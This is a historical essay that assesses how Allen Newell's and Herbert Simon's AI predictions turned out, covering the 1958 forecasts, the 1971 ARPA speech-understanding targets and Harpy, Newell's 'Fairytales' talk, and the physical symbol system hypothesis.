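# Allen Newell's predictions about artificial intelligence, 1957 to 1992, and how they turned out

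## The four ten-year forecasts of 1958

Allen Newell (1927–1992) was an American computer scientist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence. He studied physics at Stanford, left graduate study in mathematics at Princeton after a year, and in 1950 joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. He met the programmer Cliff Shaw there and, early in 1952, Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist from the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University) in Pittsburgh. In November 1954 Newell heard a talk about a program that learned to recognise patterns, which convinced him that computers could process symbols of any kind. "I never looked back", he said in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg 1991). He moved to Pittsburgh in 1955 to work with Simon. He later worked on a federal speech recognition programme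 and a general theory of the mind.

Newell, Shaw and Simon built their programs on heuristic search, which means solving a problem by trying steps chosen by rules of thumb, without examining every possibility. This is useful because the possibilities multiply quickly. In chess, each side has about 20 moves to choose from, so a player who looks three moves ahead already faces 8,000 positions.

Their first success was the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. It worked backwards from the theorem towards the axioms (Simon 1997, *Allen Newell*), using rules of thumb to choose its steps. It produced its first proof on 9 August 1956 (Laird and Rosenbloom 1992, *In Pursuit of Mind*). The three men then returned to chess, which Newell had wanted to program from the start. During 1957 and 1958 they wrote a chess program to imitate a human player, but it never played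 well. Simon said that it lost to a ten-year-old, "a pretty bright one" (Stewart 1994, *Omni Interview*).

### The address

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and the society's journal printed the address early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In the abstract, Simon and Newell explain that Simon presented the paper but that its content was joint, borrowing a line from Genesis about the voice of Jacob and the hands of Esau. The "I" in the forecasts is therefore Simon, but Newell is equally responsible for them.

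The audience worked in operations research, which applies mathematics to problems such as production scheduling. Simon told them that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known and feasible computation. Most executive decisions, he said, are ill-structured. His example was a manager drafting a sick-leave policy, who is looking for words rather than numbers. He predicted that heuristic programs would let computers work on these problems too.

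For evidence he had a handful of programs, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. One learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. The Logic Theorist found proofs. Another program designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that "a competent judge" had called aesthetically interesting. Simon admitted that successful examples were still very few. On the strength of them, and of the speed at which the research was moving, he made four forecasts for the next ten years, a period that ended in November 1967:

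1. A computer will become "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology "will take the form of computer programs", or else "of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

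Conversable Economist cuts the fourth forecast off at "qualitative statements", and without the remaining words almost any theory would satisfy it. Sullivan (1997) gives the whole sentence in a mailing list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. Simon closed with a larger, undated claim that machines would in "a visible future" handle the full range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

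### Chess

The best-known chess program of 1967 was Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. It entered ordinary tournaments that year and earned an American rating of roughly 1,400 to 1,500, the level of a modest club player. Masters start at 2,200. It beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had publicized the earlier program's loss to a child, but it was far too weak to challenge the world champion, Tigran Petrosian.

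Progress after that was steady and slow. David Levy, an International Master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he collected in 1978. In 1984 a panel of experts still could not agree whether a machine would ever defeat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Five years later two machines from Carnegie Mellon, HiTech and Deep Thought, beat grandmasters. Newell had counted between 4,000 and 5,000 different legal moves that can arise in chess, and a chance conversation about that number some twenty years later led to HiTech's hardware, which tested all of them in parallel.

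On 11 May 1997, the date given in Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ over six games. This was 39 and a half years after the address and 29 and a half years after the deadline. Simon had made a much better forecast in 1994, when he told Stewart that he had been off "by a factor of four" and that the job would take 40 years instead of ten.

Whether this made a computer "the world's chess champion" is debatable. The match was not for a title. In *Re*, a reply to Sullivan's post, Crocker (1997) objected that IBM had built the machine to beat one man and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan also thought that Kasparov had prepared poorly and had not understood the machine's weaknesses. IBM then retired Deep Blue, so neither objection could be tested. Over the next few years Kasparov and his successor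 Vladimir Kramnik drew matches against other programs. A sceptic could reasonably date the forecast's fulfilment to late 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, by 4 to 2. The forecast's escape clause covers the formal title, since the championship cycle does not admit machines. If "champion" means the strongest player, the forecast came true between 30 and 39 years late, and 1997 is a fair date to use.

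The chess forecast came true, but by a different method from Newell and Simon's. They had made their program search selectively because people do. Simon estimated that a grandmaster considers 100 possibilities or fewer, while Deep Blue examined billions for each move. Simon and Toshinori Munakata nevertheless argue in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that Deep Blue's success was due mostly to knowledge of chess. IBM had doubled the machine's speed since its loss to Kasparov in 1996. But if a program has four or five continuations to follow at each turn, doubling its speed lets it look less than half a move further ahead (log 2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.46). The grandmasters who watched saw a much larger change in its play. Simon and Munakata attributed this to a big library of openings, better valuations and an ability to weigh pieces differently in different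 kinds of position.

That accounts well for the improvement from one year to the next, but it does not show that a program could have reached Kasparov's level without enormous search. Simon seems to have known this. Gobet (2001), in his obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, remembered him as pleased by the result but disappointed that brute-force search had produced it.

### A theorem

In 1994 Simon counted the theorem forecast as fulfilled on time, but he had reworded it as "a significant mathematical theorem would be proved by a computer". The original also had the words "discover" and "new", and nothing from before November 1967 satisfies it. The nearest candidate is probably SAM's lemma, a new but hardly important result in lattice theory from the mid-1960s, which a program reached while a mathematician steered it.

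"Discover" can mean two things. In the address, Simon applied it to proofs, as when the Logic Theorist discovered a proof of a statement it had been given. In the forecast, however, a computer discovers the theorem itself, which in the stricter sense means finding something that mathematicians had not already written down and believed.

The four-colour theorem (four colours suffice for any flat map) is important, and its 1976 proof depends on a computer. But the statement dates from 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken worked out the argument, using the machine to check the long list of cases that remained. Sullivan put this proof among those that needed "computers and human thought", and preferred the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra from the 1930s. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved, without human guidance, that Robbins algebras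 are Boolean. The program found the proof but, as Sullivan noted, did not discover the theorem. If finding a proof counts as discovering a theorem, the forecast's success depends on whether this theorem was important. The problem had resisted some very good mathematicians for 60 years, but little else in mathematics depended on the answer. Someone who reads both "discover" and "important" loosely can date the forecast's success to 1996, 29 years late.

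Results from 2025 onwards make the generosity unnecessary. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produced a modest one, a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of the standard fast method needs. A far more important result came in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. Many results on the hardness of other problems had assumed the conjecture. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that a machine-checked proof came with the release. Anthropic gave its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), whose core algorithm a Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input.

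This is the earliest result that clearly satisfies all three words of the forecast. The theorem is important, a machine proved it, and the machine found the opposite of what the hypothesis asserted. The forecast was then almost 59 years overdue. One could still object that people had posed the question and the machine only had to answer yes or no. The same objection applies to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) describes the counterexample that an Anthropic model found and the company posted on 2 December.

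It applies much less to matrix multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released on 24 November, that the fastest possible method for multiplying large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2. The AI supplied the content of the theorem as well as its proof. The choice between October and November hardly affects the score.

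### Music

The forecast about music looked like the safest of the four, because the ILLIAC program already existed when Simon spoke. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used the computer to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, by having it generate notes at random and reject those that broke the rules of counterpoint.

Simon counted the forecast as a success because of a test he ran himself. He played recordings of the *Suite* and of a later *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and they found the music aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music", he told Stewart. That was true, but the forecast did require critics to find "considerable aesthetic value" in it. Playing the recordings blind was a sensible precaution, but a milder question put to a few musicians Simon had picked himself did not meet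 that standard, and by its own wording the forecast failed in 1967.

When the music forecast came true, if it has, is harder to say. A strong candidate is David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which analysed a composer's scores and wrote new pieces in the same style. George Johnson (1997), in *Undiscovered Bach? No, a Computer Wrote It*, reported on a concert at the University of Oregon where the audience heard one piece by Bach, one by a music professor imitating Bach, and one by the program. The audience thought the program's piece was the real Bach. That was 30 years after the deadline, and the judges were again not critics. Passing for Bach also shows skill at pastiche, which critics usually rate well below a composer's own voice.

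Generative systems have since made computer music common. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's country downloads chart, which measures sales and requires only a few thousand to reach first place. Music criticism has no objective test comparable to a chess result or a proof checker, and critics have reached no consensus on the year in which the forecast came true. A lenient judge could choose 1997, while a strict one could still consider the forecast open in 2026.

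### Psychology

Newell and Simon had a specific idea of what it meant for a theory to take the form of a program. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory to predict how a person would perform on a given task and to specify the processes and mechanisms behind the performance. A running program does both. *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, the SSRC's report on a 1958 summer institute, described the aim as making a computer take the same inputs as a laboratory subject and give approximately the same symbolic outputs.

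Few psychologists worked this way in 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had still run no cognitive simulations by 1969, even though its co-founder George Miller favoured the new psychology. In 1965–66 the centre's computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. At Carnegie, Newell, Simon and a colleague had federal money for simulation from about 1961, but Simon recalled that most of the younger psychologists there "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared".

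In 1994 Simon acknowledged that one might "quibble about the word *most*" but otherwise counted the psychology forecast among those that came true within ten years. His letters to Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein weaken that claim. In them he accepted their explanation of why psychologists were so slow to adopt the computer, and he agreed that personal computers, which reached laboratories only in the late 1970s, had made the difference.

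The clause about "qualitative statements" broadens the forecast considerably. A psychologist who writes that short-term memory holds a few items, or that people retrieve a word by searching a store, has not written a program, but the claim can easily be read as a rough description of one. On that reading, much of cognitive psychology qualified by the 1980s, when psychologists routinely spoke of encoding, storage and retrieval. Theories of attachment, personality or group prejudice still do not usually qualify, because they are not about programs in any sense that their authors would recognise. By Simon's last years, according to Gobet, connectionism (models built from networks of simple neuron-like units) and then neuroscience were displacing his kind of psychology. Connectionist models run on computers, so they arguably count towards the forecast, even though they helped displace his approach.

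The forecast about psychology failed in 1967 and came partly true for cognitive psychology 15 or 20 years late. It has probably never come true for "most theories in psychology", though nobody seems to have counted them.

### Bellman's letter and Simon's verdict

The first public objection came within months from Richard Bellman, the mathematician who invented dynamic programming and who, like Newell, worked at RAND. His letter reached the journal on 20 March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*. In *Letter to the Editor*, Bellman (1958) offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." He also thought it irresponsible to write that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words as applied to machines.

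In their reply, *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) divided the complaint into three charges, that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and addressed each in turn. They defended their vocabulary, writing that they had not explained the terms because the terms meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

Bellman was right about the dates. Whether the forecasts were irresponsible depends more on what such forecasts are for. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who built HiTech, had laughed at the chess forecast because he had read the papers on the program behind it and knew how far it was from master strength. When he raised this with Simon years later, Simon answered that predictions of this kind "galvanized the field toward certain important goals", according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. But Simon also excused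 being late on chess by telling Stewart that he had expected a huge increase in effort that never came, which suggests that the forecast did not galvanise enough people.

Simon never retracted the forecasts. In September 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded all four forecasts as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons, and wrote, "Some people never seem to learn". His verdict is hard to accept because the forecasts included a deadline. It is easier to accept if they are judged on direction, since Simon had said in 1957 that machines would play championship chess and find important mathematics,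 and they now do both.

In 1965 Simon asserted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any job a human could do. This forecast often gets mixed up with the four from 1958, but Simon made it without Newell. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI who knew both men well, calls it "farfetched stuff" in *This Could Be Important* and adds that it had not come true in fifty years either.

No verdict by Newell on the four forecasts is known, although he was the partner who went on trying to build the machines. He did make other predictions. Newell (1985) expected the sciences to spend more of their effort on building systems that do science themselves, until the line between science and AI blurred. About ten years earlier, he told McCorduck that machines would go on getting smarter and that "There won't be much left for humans to do", but he gave no date. He dismissed the comfortable idea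 that machines and people would each keep to what they did best.

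## The 1971 speech understanding targets and the essay "Fairytales"

In 1971 Newell helped write an unusually clear engineering target for machines that understand speech. It stated what a machine must do, under what conditions and by what date, so that anyone could tell afterwards whether the builders had succeeded. Five years later he gave "Fairytales", a talk about the future of computers that has no dates and is mostly hope. The 1958 forecasts fall between the two, since they had a deadline but used words like "important" and "considerable" where a target would have had a number.

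### The study group

In 1970 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, was considering a large programme in speech understanding. It asked Newell to lead the writing of a study group's report. He did no speech research, and according to *In Pursuit of Mind* ARPA chose him for that reason. Unlike other members of the group, he presumably had no method of his own to favour. The published report has nine authors, including Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon and William Woods of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), and both institutions went on to build speech systems with ARPA's money. Newell chaired the programme's steering committee but led none of the teams. The targets were therefore set jointly, in part by people who would have to meet them.

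The targets were still ambitious. People leave no gaps between words in connected speech, so a machine has to work out where each word starts while also identifying the word. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, recalled an "almost total lack of experience" with such systems in 1971. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) gives the full list of requirements, which ends with a forecast that the system should be demonstrable in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success". The 1958 address contained no such plain acknowledgment that the work might fail.

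Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met the targets in 1976:

| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech | Yes |
| Many cooperative speakers of General American | Five speakers, three men and two women |
| Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 to 30 training sentences from each |
| Vocabulary of 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words |
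| Highly artificial syntax | On average, 33 words possible at each point |
| Highly constrained task | Retrieving documents |
| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% |
| A few times real time on a machine running 100 million instructions a second (about 300 million instructions per second of speech) | 28 million instructions per second of speech |
| Demonstration in 1976 | September 1976 |

Harpy met or beat every numerical target. The target for speakers was only "many", and Harpy handled five, which is the weakest result in the table. The targets also included "graceful interaction", which nobody had defined and which Reddy left out of his own comparison.

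Harpy got every word right in 91% of its test sentences, but its semantic accuracy was higher, at 95%, because it could get a word wrong and still respond correctly. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989) distinguishes transcription, which turns speech into text without regard for meaning, from understanding, which turns it into the right action. Suppose a user with a list of publications on the screen asks, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The right action is to cut the list down to publications by those two authors. If the machine gets "any" wrong but still cuts the list correctly, it has made a sentence error but no semantic error.

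Its rivals did less well. Reddy put the semantic error of Carnegie Mellon's other system, Hearsay-II, at about 16%. Erman and colleagues later reported that 90% of its interpretations were correct, which was borderline for the target. BBN's HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") understood 44% of its test sentences, and a system from the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica understood 24%.

### How Harpy worked

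Harpy combined two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems. Hearsay-I, which Reddy's group demonstrated in June 1972, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning and always pursued its best guess so far. Over a wide range of tasks it got 69% of sentences wrong. In April 1974 James Baker demonstrated Dragon, which held all its knowledge in a single network and searched every path through it at once. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong but ran five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre then built Harpy, which used Dragon's kind of network with a search that needed much less computation.

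Harpy's builders started from a grammar that defined every sentence a user was allowed to say. They replaced each word with its possible pronunciations and added rules for how sounds change where two words meet. They compiled this in advance into one network, in which each complete path was one way to pronounce a permitted sentence.

Harpy divided speech into short segments and compared each one with stored templates of the speaker's speech sounds. It worked through the network from left to right, extending paths and scoring each by how well it matched. After every segment, it kept only the best path and those with scores close to the best. The best path at the end gave the sentence.

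Dropping weak paths is called beam search, a kind of heuristic search. Erman and colleagues describe a listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "brings" from "rings" and so has four possible phrases to consider. Ten such ambiguities would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible phrases. Harpy could keep both "till" and "tell" until later sounds matched one of them better, and it never had to go back and start again. However, it could permanently lose the correct sentence if one stretch of sound matched badly. Dragon, which dropped nothing, always found the best match in its network.

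The study group's report had described six levels of knowledge, running from the acoustic signal up to meaning, and all the teams tried to combine several of them. Hearsay-II took this idea furthest. It had independent programs for syllables, words, phrases and so on, which communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard. Each program added a hypothesis when it found something there that it could use. In one worked example, the grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and checking them against the sound ruled out 277.

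Newell had imagined something similar in 1962, when he wrote of "a set of workers, all looking at the same blackboard". Harpy used much the same knowledge about words and grammar as Hearsay-II, but its builders settled in advance how the pieces fitted together, so the program had nothing to coordinate while it ran. With the same grammar, it was more accurate than Hearsay-II and 2 to 20 times faster. Hearsay-II was easier to change, because its builders could add or remove one source of knowledge without rebuilding the rest, but ease of change was not one of the targets.

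### How much the grammar helped

The "highly artificial syntax" made Harpy's task much easier. Picking one word out of 1,011 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,011 ≈ 9.98), while picking one out of 33 takes about 5 (log₂ 33 ≈ 5.04). By this rough measure, the grammar supplied about half the information Harpy needed to identify a word before it processed any sound.

Hearsay-II provides a more direct test, because its team tried the same 1,011 words with two grammars. According to Reddy, sentence errors rose from 16% to 42% and semantic errors from 16% to 26% when the team moved from Harpy's grammar to a more complex one. HWIM's poor score should also be judged in light of its travel-planning grammar, which permitted roughly 195 words at each point. The four scores therefore do not rank the four designs fairly.

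All of this was within the rules, because the study group had openly asked for an artificial syntax and a constrained task, but it limits what the success meant. Harpy could only match a speaker's words to a sentence in its network, so it had no good way to handle a question its builders had not foreseen. Reddy acknowledged that the network took a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, although he thought his group could get round this by keeping most of the network on disk.

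The targets measured some of what users needed. Semantic error was a good measure, because a person looking for a document cares more about getting it than about whether the machine recognized every word. The speed target was less useful because the study group had set it as a budget of instructions and assumed a very fast computer. Harpy ran on a PDP-10 that executed perhaps 0.4 million instructions a second, so it needed more than a minute to process each second of speech. Few people would have waited that long when they could type. A colleague, Oleinick, later used a machine with many processors to run a version faster than real time on several tasks.

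Harpy also depended on knowing the speaker. In a separate test on strings of digits, it got 2% of the digits wrong with templates made for each speaker and 7% wrong with general templates, across 20 speakers. Over the telephone, the error rate rose to as much as 11%. If errors are independent, a 7% error rate means Harpy would get every digit of a seven-digit telephone number right only about 60% of the time (0.93⁷ ≈ 0.60).

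The choice of understanding over transcription looks odd today. Even in 1989, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* called the uses of transcription "rather artificial" and doubted that a machine could transcribe without some grasp of the message. Dictation and automatic captions have since become ordinary products. The study group judged very well what engineers could build in five years, but was less accurate about what people would want speech systems to do.

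### Building to specifications

Newell returned to the subject at the 1977 international AI conference with a two-page paper, *Reflections on Obtaining Science through Building Systems*. Its title fits a conviction he had held since 1955, when he first designed a chess program. He said then that such mechanisms were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work, so the only way to find out was to build one.

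Reddy made this case more fully, drawing on the speech programme itself. The designer of a speech system faces 10 to 15 major decisions, each with 3 to 10 reasonable options, which he estimated gives between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The choices affect one another, so nobody can test them one at a time outside a complete system. His group therefore built a series of "throw-away" systems, ignoring parts of the problem in each and using what it learned in the next. This seems to explain why Harpy succeeded, since it took its best features from two systems that had fallen well short. To repeat that success, a sponsor would have to pay for several systems that nobody intended to keep, and hold the specification steady while the builders changed almost everything else.

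Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction "realized on time and within budget". He ran the winning laboratory, but the figures support his claim. This is the best result in Newell's record as a forecaster, though the forecasters also had a say in the tests and received ARPA money to help them pass.

*In Pursuit of Mind* traces later systems based on hidden Markov models, which add probabilities to a network like Harpy's, back to Harpy. Dragon seems the closer ancestor, since it already used a Markov model. Lippmann (1997) found that machines still often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clearly read speech. By 2026, ordinary phones could transcribe unrestricted speech from people they had no training data for, and millions of users talked aloud with chatbots.

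### "Fairytales"

Newell gave the talk on 17 September 1976 at a Carnegie Mellon party for two new professorships, one of them his. Harpy was first demonstrated that same month. The text appears, with a note giving the date of the talk, in *Mind Matters* (1992), the university's booklet for a symposium held in his honour three months after he died.

A campus publication called *FOCUS* printed *Fairytales* in December 1976, and the SIGART Bulletin, a newsletter for AI researchers, ran it over two pages the same year (Newell 1976). AI Magazine's *Vol. 13 No. 4* (1992) carried a piece of the same title under Newell's name, two months after the booklet. All three are almost certainly the same text, apart from any small edits. The essay's optimism dates from 1976, when few people had a computer at home, though a reader who finds it in the 1992 magazine could easily take it for Newell's last word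 on computers.

Newell argued that adults are children with respect to the future, since they do not know what is coming and find it frightening. He thought fairy tales help children through such a time by promising trials and then a happy ending. He believed technology should aim to build the enchanted world of these stories, and he called the computer "the technology of enchantment", which he said he meant literally. Computers apply knowledge to action to reach a goal, which was his definition of intelligent behaviour, and they were getting smaller and cheaper every year. He concluded that people could build intelligence into all the "nooks and crannies" of the world. His examples included brakes that know how to stop on a wet road, instruments that converse with their users, bridges that watch over the people crossing them, and little boxes that do your income tax.

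He then took up the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who starts an enchanted broom carrying water and cannot stop it. He thought two "half-fallacies" gave the story its force. One was that technology is rigid and unthinking. Newell replied that the broom was a program with a bug, running on a system with no panic button. He said early computer systems, such as those for billing, had been rigid because memory and processing cost too much for a program to take many circumstances into account. Once both were cheap, the brooms themselves could "know enough to stop when things go wrong".

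The other half-fallacy is that the harm from technology always outweighs its benefits in the end. Newell took this seriously and pointed to the strip mines of Western Pennsylvania and to the loggers who had stripped its hillsides three times in forty years. But he believed computers were different, because better ones used less energy and material, and because they could also track how people used everything else.

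Some of this can be checked, although Newell gave no dates for it. He said that computers would keep getting smaller, cheaper, faster, more reliable and more energy-efficient, all at the same time. He was right for about thirty years. Since the mid-2000s, chip makers have been unable to raise processor speeds much without overheating the chips, so one of the trade-offs he had dismissed has returned, but the cost and energy per calculation have continued to fall.

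Newell's claim about nooks and crannies has held up best. Mercedes-Benz began selling cars with electronic antilock brakes in 1978, and tax programs for home computers arrived in the 1980s. Engineers now fit some bridges with sensors that measure strain and movement, and people talk to their phones and get answers. Newell also wanted streetlights that would guide people so nobody got lost, but people now get directions from their phones instead.

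Newell was wrong about computing's effect on the environment. He wrote that "for a long time to come", the more computing people had, "the less will it impact our environment". The impact of each calculation has fallen, but people do so much more computing that the total impact has grown. Data centres used roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the share is rising. Newell had argued that nobody could obtain immense processing power by freezing the technology and buying more of it. He does not seem to have considered that people might improve the technology and also buy far more of it.

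The reply about the broom is half right. Programs can now take account of far more circumstances than was practical in 1976, but some still fail to stop when they should, so cheap memory did not remove the problem.

The rest of the essay expresses hopes that no event could prove right or wrong. Newell wanted streetlights that "care about those who stand under them" and machines that would bring wisdom to every decision. He did not promise any of this. He said that the happy ending would not come automatically and that the hero of a fairy tale has to grow in virtue to reach it. He called it a matter of faith that people would manage to do so.

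## The hypothesis that intelligence is symbol manipulation

Newell's best-known claim concerns what intelligence is, so it has no deadline, unlike the forecasts of 1958 and the speech targets of 1971. He and Simon presented it in Minneapolis on 20 October 1975, in their lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The lecture was published the following March as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They called the claim the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

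### What a physical symbol system is

For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a set of charges in a memory chip. Symbols that are physically related in some way, such as by being side by side, form an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that has a collection of expressions and processes that create, change, copy and destroy them.

An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

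Newell and Simon gave the example of a program that solves simple equations. Suppose it stores 5X + 3 = 2X + 15 under the name EQ1. That name designates the equation, because the program can use it to find and change the equation. The expression SUBTRACT 2X EQ1 designates a process, and the program interprets it by subtracting 2X from both sides, which leaves 3X + 3 = 15. The program then compares this with the goal form, X = some number, and finds an extra 3 on the left. It subtracts 3 from both sides to get 3X = 12, then divides by 3 to get X = 4.

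Newell and Simon also required that any symbol be able to designate any expression, and that the system have an expression for every process it can carry out. The system must be able to create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions must last until the system changes or deletes them, and it must be able to hold an essentially unlimited number. They acknowledged that ordinary computers fit this description well.

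Newell and Simon made what they called an "architectural assertion", that the intelligent machine will itself be organised as a symbol system. This goes further than claiming that a computer could be intelligent. Many people already accepted that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that someone can specify, including whatever the brain computes. The difference matters later, when the machine is a neural network running on a computer.

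### Two claims and the evidence for them

"Sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon used general intelligence to mean intelligence with the scope seen in human action. A system with this intelligence can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings "in any real situation", within some limits of speed and complexity.

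One generally intelligent machine that was not a symbol system would refute the claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence. The claim that they are sufficient is much harder to refute, because whenever a program fails, defenders of the claim can say that a better organisation would have worked. Fifty years of failure would make this claim less believable but would not disprove it.

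Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. They compared it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, which are short qualitative statements that guide what scientists look for. The comparison with germ theory is imperfect because that theory survives even though, as they acknowledged, many diseases have other causes. Under the hypothesis, symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence, so an exception would refute it.

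Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol manipulation is sufficient for intelligence came from twenty years of programs, starting with the Logic Theorist. They admitted that few performed at an expert level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. Programs that had to see, hear or move about fell far short of human ability.

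Newell and Simon relied on psychology to argue that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. At best this shows that one intelligent species is a symbol system, so Newell and Simon also pointed to the lack of rival theories. Neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had described a mechanism that could handle complex tasks. Writing alone in 1980, Newell repeated the argument, saying that the advances made with symbol systems "far outstrip" those of other approaches, including neural nets (quoted in Rosenbloom, 2023, *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*). This was true in 1980, but the case for necessity would be weakened as soon as another approach worked.

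### The hypothesis about search

The lecture's other hypothesis is that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating expressions and modifying them until one passes the test for a solution. A poor equation solver could substitute X = 1, X = 2 and so on until a number worked. The program above does much better because it uses the difference between its current equation and the target form. If each step offers B choices and the solution is D steps away, the tree of possibilities has B^D branches. For this program B is 1, so it never takes a wrong step. Newell and Simon concluded that a system with more knowledge needs less search, and that the amount of search is therefore not a measure of intelligence.

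The search hypothesis presupposes symbol systems, but the physical symbol system hypothesis could be true without it, if symbol systems solved problems in some other way. The search hypothesis has had a mixed record. Newell and Simon thought experience had made brute-force search a "much less promising" route to good chess, but Deep Blue succeeded with it in 1997. On the other hand, as late as 2023 Rosenbloom wrote that no neural network had mastered games like chess without an explicit search. The following year Google DeepMind trained a network that played online blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching. Its training still depended on search, because it learned from positions scored by a conventional chess program that does.

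### Objections and Nilsson's defence

Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the early mobile robot Shakey, published a defence of the symbol hypothesis in 2007. Rosenbloom summarises Nilsson's replies to four general objections, which cover most of what the best-known critics said.

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people do not follow rules, which counts against sufficiency. An experienced driver sees what to do in a situation, and what matters in it depends on the context. A programmer who adds rules for recognising the context will need further rules for applying those. Newell and Simon partly answered this in the lecture when they suggested that a chess master recognises something like 50,000 patterns and associates actions with them, which treats skill as a very large store of symbols.

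Nilsson answered the broader complaint, that much of intelligence is not symbolic, by letting the system use numbers as well, which concedes a good deal. Rosenbloom points out that a symbol system can in principle do any arithmetic, so the claim that symbols are sufficient still holds in a weak form. But when successful programs mix symbols with probabilities or neural activations, their success doesn't show that symbols alone are enough. Speed is also a problem, because Newell and Simon included limits of speed in their definition. If a mind has to do statistical work as fast as it takes symbolic steps, building the statistics out of symbolic steps will be too slow.

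John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is usually presented as an attack on the same claim. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His written answers convince the people outside that he knows the language, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Newell and Simon's hypothesis, however, is about intelligent action, and the room acts intelligently by Searle's own description. His argument is a stronger objection to the claim that symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence, since he thought that human minds depend on the biology of the brain. Nilsson replied that the brain is computational, which is the point in dispute.

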